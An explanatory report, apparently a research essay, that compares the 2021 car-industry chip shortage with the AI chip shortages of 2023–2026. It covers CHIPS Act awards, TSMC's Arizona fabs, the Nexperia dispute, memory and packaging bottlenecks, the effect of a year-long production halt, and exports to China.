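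In *After the CHIPS Act*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kannan and Feldgoise (2022) supported the law but thought it would not achieve its aims by itself. They agreed that extra capacity would soften the effect of accidents and surges in demand, but a new fab does not prevent bad forecasts like the carmakers' in 2020. The government's plan encouraged buyers to commit to future purchases at fixed prices. Kannan and Feldgoise doubted that encouragement alone would change buyers' behaviour, and suggested bringing the main companies together regularly to compare forecasts and explain how they would cope with a crisis.

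There was also scepticism about the jobs the incentives would create. The industry's trade association expected about 89,000 directly in fabs, but Hunt estimated 27,000, of which only about 4,400 would go to low-skilled technical workers.

### Awards and changes under the Trump administration

By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies, plus $5.5 billion in loans. About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic and 20% for leading-edge memory, close to what Hunt had advised. Only 10%, or about $3 billion, was for current-generation and mature chips. Even Hunt had proposed more than that, with $4–9 billion for legacy logic on top of the $2 billion reserve.

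Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but, as far as public records show, still had no final award in June 2026. They include Microchip Technology, which makes microcontrollers, and Analog Devices, which makes analog chips. Both kinds of chips ran short in 2021.

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to scrap the law and argued that tariffs were a better incentive. His administration has mostly renegotiated awards instead. As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted federal grants to cover no more than about 4% of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million.

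In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for a 9.9% stake. It also freed Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, which left the government with less power to make the company build. Intel had already delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

Congress also raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% in 2025. Only fabs that start construction before 31 December 2026 qualify, which gives companies a strong reason to start building before then.

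### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab was due to start mass production in 2024 but slipped to 2025, because the company could not find enough workers to install the equipment. It now makes 4 nm chips at a profit. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives an idea of the scale for one customer, Apple. The other fabs are at earlier stages:

| Fab | Status in late 2026 |
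|---|---|
| First | Making 4 nm chips |
| Second | Due to receive equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026; 3 nm production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Due to receive equipment in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no public production date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for equipment, and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives those for 3 nm production and the fifth fab. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that in July TSMC had promised another $100 billion for at least four more fabs and for packaging plants.

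TSMC's Arizona operation still brought in only 3 to 4% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* that Arizona's revenue was a little over NT$40 billion, out of about NT$1.2 trillion for the whole company.

Good figures for Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity are scarce. Hunt's summary gives 85% for 2021, but his table of capacity at 4–5 nm works out to 67%, with 31% in South Korea, and Kannan and Feldgoise use those lower numbers. Whichever figure is right, TSMC's Arizona site has not changed Taiwan's position much. It will not make 3 nm chips in volume until late 2027 and has no 2 nm production yet, so TSMC's newest chips still come from Taiwan.

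Some of the AI chips made in Arizona are sent to Taiwan for packaging, because most of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity is there. Kannan and Feldgoise warned about this in 2022, pointing out that the law allowed subsidies for packaging but did not require any, and that at least 81% of the value added in assembly, testing and packaging in 2019 came from China and the rest of East Asia. TSMC has since started building its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, a packaging company with an award of up to $407 million, has delayed the expected start of production at its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. Until such plants open, an American fab gives only partial protection against losing supply from Taiwan.

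### The Nexperia dispute

Packaging was also the weak point when China stopped Nexperia's exports in October 2025. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, Wingtech. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that tests and packages chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China could therefore cut off most of Nexperia's customers without controlling its European fabs.

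Hunt had considered a case like this in 2022. Many of Nexperia's products are discretes, single components such as transistors and diodes. China had about a third of the world's capacity to make them, but Hunt recommended no subsidies for discretes because Japan and Europe could usually supply substitutes. For the same reason, he thought China had "little incentive to strategically cut off U.S. access" and was unlikely to restrict exports except in a conflict over Taiwan. China restricted exports less than four years later, without such a conflict. Hunt was right that other companies make similar parts, but carmakers still had to qualify those parts before using them.

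The cause in 2025 was political, whereas in 2021 it was mostly excess demand. But carmakers were in much the same position. They relied on one supplier for very cheap parts and could not replace it quickly. This suggests that nobody had fixed the weakness that the 2021 shortage exposed. The CHIPS Act could hardly have fixed it, since it put little money into simple chips and could not make carmakers hold more stock or approve second suppliers in advance.

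The dispute has since divided the supply chain further. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) described the Chinese business separating itself from the European factories. In November 2026, Nexperia sued Wingtech for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Legacy capacity may also tighten. TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer mature-node chips so it can make more leading-edge ones, and other large chipmakers have signalled similar cuts. By November 2026, Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" as suppliers moved capacity to AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

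## What the car industry's shortage does and does not show about AI chips

People who cite the car shortage as a warning about AI rely on three premises:

- AI progress needs a steady flow of new chips.
- Chipmakers cannot expand or replace that flow quickly.
- A war, an accident or a government could cut the flow, or other buyers could take the chips.

The car shortage is very good evidence that chip supply grows slowly. Carmakers could not speed up that growth by paying more, and AI chips come from the same kind of factory. The shortage is also good evidence that a buyer can lose its supply to others, as carmakers did after cancelling their orders. It is weaker evidence about cuts to supply, because each of the 2021 accidents stopped only a few plants. It is almost no evidence that AI progress needs new chips, because an AI company can keep using the chips it already has, whereas a carmaker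 needs new ones for every car it sells.

Since 2023 AI companies have had chip shortages of their own, which are a better test.

### The AI chip shortages of 2023 to 2026

An AI chip combines one or more processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips that feed the processors data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. Processors, HBM and advanced packaging have all run short at some point.

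Packaging was the limit on AI chip supply in 2023. Nearly every major AI chip depends on a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC has since greatly expanded its CoWoS capacity, and by spring 2026 processors and memory were scarcer than packaging. Packaging still caused trouble for some companies. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging constraints.

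In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit on new AI data centres was electricity. AI companies could still get more chips by outbidding other industries for production slots, but by late 2025 few such slots were left. TSMC's 3 nm lines, which make the newest processors from Nvidia and Google, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. TSMC sometimes exceeded 100%, partly by delaying maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could make. By spring 2026, customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

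Memory ran short at the same time. Making a gigabyte of HBM takes as many wafers as making three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker that shifts wafers to HBM produces less DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and prices for flash memory, which stores data long-term, rose by more than 300%.

The shortage had not eased by autumn 2026. In April Wei had expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC told investors on 15 October that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow in the longer term, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, but it is due to start mass production in the first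 half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

Memory gives the clearest evidence that higher spending cannot quickly increase chip supply. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were about 4% higher, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*.

SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, says the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has an interest in saying so, because customers who expect scarcity sign longer contracts and its share price had halved since mid-year. But its customers seem to believe it. They have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

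### HBM as the missing part

A shortage of HBM can delay AI chips, just as a shortage of microcontrollers delayed cars, because the processor is useless without its memory. In March 2026 Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, named memory as the bottleneck. Two months earlier Wei had said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers. Both can be right, because companies have different contracts, and more memory does not help a company that is short of wafers, and vice versa.

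More HBM does not always mean more AI chips, because each generation of chips uses more HBM per chip. If HBM production doubles and the next chip carries twice as much, there is only enough memory for the same number of chips as before, although each chip is more powerful.

Unlike carmakers, which were minor customers with a weak claim on foundries, AI companies are now the customers that chipmakers most want. 郑 reported that high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. AI also accounts for most demand for DRAM. The three big memory makers acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

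Phone and PC makers are now in roughly the same position as carmakers in 2021. In spring 2026, analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% that year. At the moment, then, AI is taking chips from other industries rather than losing chips to them.

However, TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears. AI companies also compete with one another, and CNAS reports that Google could not meet its 2026 production targets because it had not secured enough capacity. University researchers are in the weakest position. Congress gave $30 million for 2026 to the main federal programme that provides them with computing power, while the largest technology companies planned to spend about $690 billion that year, mostly on AI.

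Outbidding other industries for wafers can also raise AI output only for a limited time. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Suppose that AI chips take 20% of a foundry's wafers, that capacity grows by 8% a year, and that each wafer always yields the same computing power. AI output can triple in the first year if AI's share of the wafers rises to 56%. Tripling it again in the second year would take 154% of the wafers. Better designs get more computing power from each wafer, so the actual limit comes later.

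Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, makes a similar argument about the leading AI developers. Most AI compute probably belongs to other users, so the leaders' compute can grow faster than total chip production for a few years as they take a larger share. After that, its growth depends on how fast the world makes chips.

None of these shortages showed what happens when supply is cut, because the fabs were running harder than ever. But the shortages suggest that production lost in an accident would be very hard to replace. After the fire at Naka in 2021, Renesas could not move all its production because other fabs were full. TSMC's advanced fabs are full now, and far fewer companies could take over their work.

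### Whether the post-pandemic glut caused today's scarcity

CNAS argues that the two shortages are connected. In its account, chipmakers expanded in response to the pandemic shortage, but many of the orders were duplicates, so chipmakers were left with excess capacity and large losses. That made them cautious just as AI demand began to grow rapidly. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Because fabs take years to build, the lower investment would affect supply from about 2025 onward.

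The memory industry would probably have behaved much the same without a pandemic, although the timing fits and Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The industry has always gone through booms and busts, because demand can change in months while new capacity takes years. High prices lead every company to build, the new fabs open together, and prices collapse. These cycles reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Memory makers were losing money at the time, and companies in that position cut investment whatever caused the glut.

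The pandemic may still have made this cycle worse than usual, since people bought laptops and consoles early and then stopped. The carmakers' double orders are a much less likely cause, because they were mostly for legacy chips, and a surplus of microcontroller capacity is not a reason to build fewer fabs for HBM or 3 nm processors.

Caution also cannot explain the size of the gap between supply and demand. If demand for TSMC's advanced chips was three times its capacity, keeping investment at the 2022 level would have narrowed the gap but not come close to closing it. By 2026 memory producers also had a reason for restraint besides fear of another bust. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says they are deliberately putting profitability ahead of volume. SK Hynix kept about 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, so the shortage was not hurting it financially.

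So the glut probably contributed to the memory shortage. It is less clear that the glut did much to hold TSMC back, and doubtful that the car shortage in particular mattered.

A similar glut could follow this shortage. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028 and warns of double ordering in servers. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. But TechInsights thinks the memory market is becoming less cyclical, because most HBM is not a commodity. TSMC is also checking its customers' claims more carefully. 박 reported that it has sent a team to the United States to see whether the data centres and power supplies for these chips are being built.

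A glut would at first help AI companies because chips would be cheap. But chipmakers would probably cut investment again, and the next surge in demand would run into the same limit.

### What a year without new chips would do

An AI developer can keep using its installed chips during a shortage, just as a driver can keep using an old car when the factories close. The companies that assemble AI servers would be in the carmaker's position.

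But AI compute is growing much faster than the number of cars. CNAS estimates that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold annually. If production tripled every year, it might be 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27. The fourth year's 27 units would be about twice the 13 made in the first three years combined. If production stopped for that whole year, the world would end it with 13 units, about a third of the 40 it had planned on.

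The calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at the same rate and that nobody retires any chips. If the installed stock would have grown by some factor during the year, a year-long halt leaves a share of the planned stock equal to one divided by that factor. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year, and at that rate a halt would leave 38% of the planned stock. If limits on wafers and memory slowed growth to 1.5 times a year, a halt would leave 67%. A six-month halt at the tripling rate would leave 58%.

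Chip failures would make the loss somewhat larger. Owners would probably respond by keeping old chips longer. Meta has already said it will extend the life of some older data centres because it cannot buy servers fast enough. Old chips have also kept their value. By spring 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

If production then resumed where it had left off and tripled every year again, it would stay one year behind the original plan. That would be a serious loss, but unlike the idle car plants, existing AI services would keep running. Companies would have to divide a fixed amount of compute between customers, research and training. Some already do this on a smaller scale. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours to manage demand.

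The example describes a total halt in production. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, some production elsewhere would continue, but recovery could take much longer than a year.

### Whether better algorithms could make up for missing chips

One objection is that AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If better methods matter most, a year without new chips might not slow AI much.

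However, Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. According to 机器之心, his reasons are that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) all use a great deal of it. Even when the final training run is fairly small, the research behind it can take an enormous amount of compute.

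Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By the end of the year's halt, research compute would be at a third of the planned level. With the same labour, software progress would then run at (1/3)^0.45, or about 61%, of its planned speed. The slowdown could be larger, because AI systems now do some of the labour, and they need chips too.

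The exponents are only one way to model the process. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows AI agents' progress towards longer tasks. They assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips. If one is likely, the objection from efficiency is much stronger than these models suggest.

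AI companies' spending is probably better evidence than either model. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money went to serving customers rather than to research. Still, a company that could easily replace chips with ideas would not be quadrupling its compute spending every year.

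A short halt might still pass without a visible slowdown. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) guesses that AI progress would slow only two or three years after compute growth did. AI did much less of the research then, so the lag could be quite different now.

### Scarcity and chip exports to China

If fabs cannot make enough AI chips for everyone, governments have to care more about who gets them. CNAS argues that every AI chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. This applies even to older chips such as Nvidia's H200, because they use the same scarce wafers, HBM and packaging as newer ones. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

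American rules allow H200 sales to China if the exporter certifies that the sales will not divert capacity from the US market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this. It also wants exported chips to carry technology that verifies their location and HBM sales to be limited to approved chip designers.

Supporters of limited sales argue that letting Chinese companies buy American chips keeps them dependent on those chips and slows the development of Chinese alternatives. If so, a complete ban gives China's chipmakers a protected home market. CNAS replies that the Chinese government is already spending billions on domestic chips and will continue with or without American sales, and that chip sales alone do not create lasting dependence.

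The Nvidia case is good evidence that sales to China can reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, though probably not one for one, since TSMC makes the H200 on an older node than Vera Rubin. The harm to American buyers also depends on chips being their main constraint. When electricity was the main constraint, an extra chip might have sat unused in the United States, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. By 2026 chips were more often the main constraint, which strengthens CNAS's case for as long as the shortage lasts.

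But scarcity does not show whether sales to China slow its chip industry, and a supporter of exports could accept some harm to American buyers in order to keep China dependent. CNAS favours large exports to allies, partly because most of those chips go into data centres that American companies are building abroad, so it is not arguing that the United States should keep all its chips at home.
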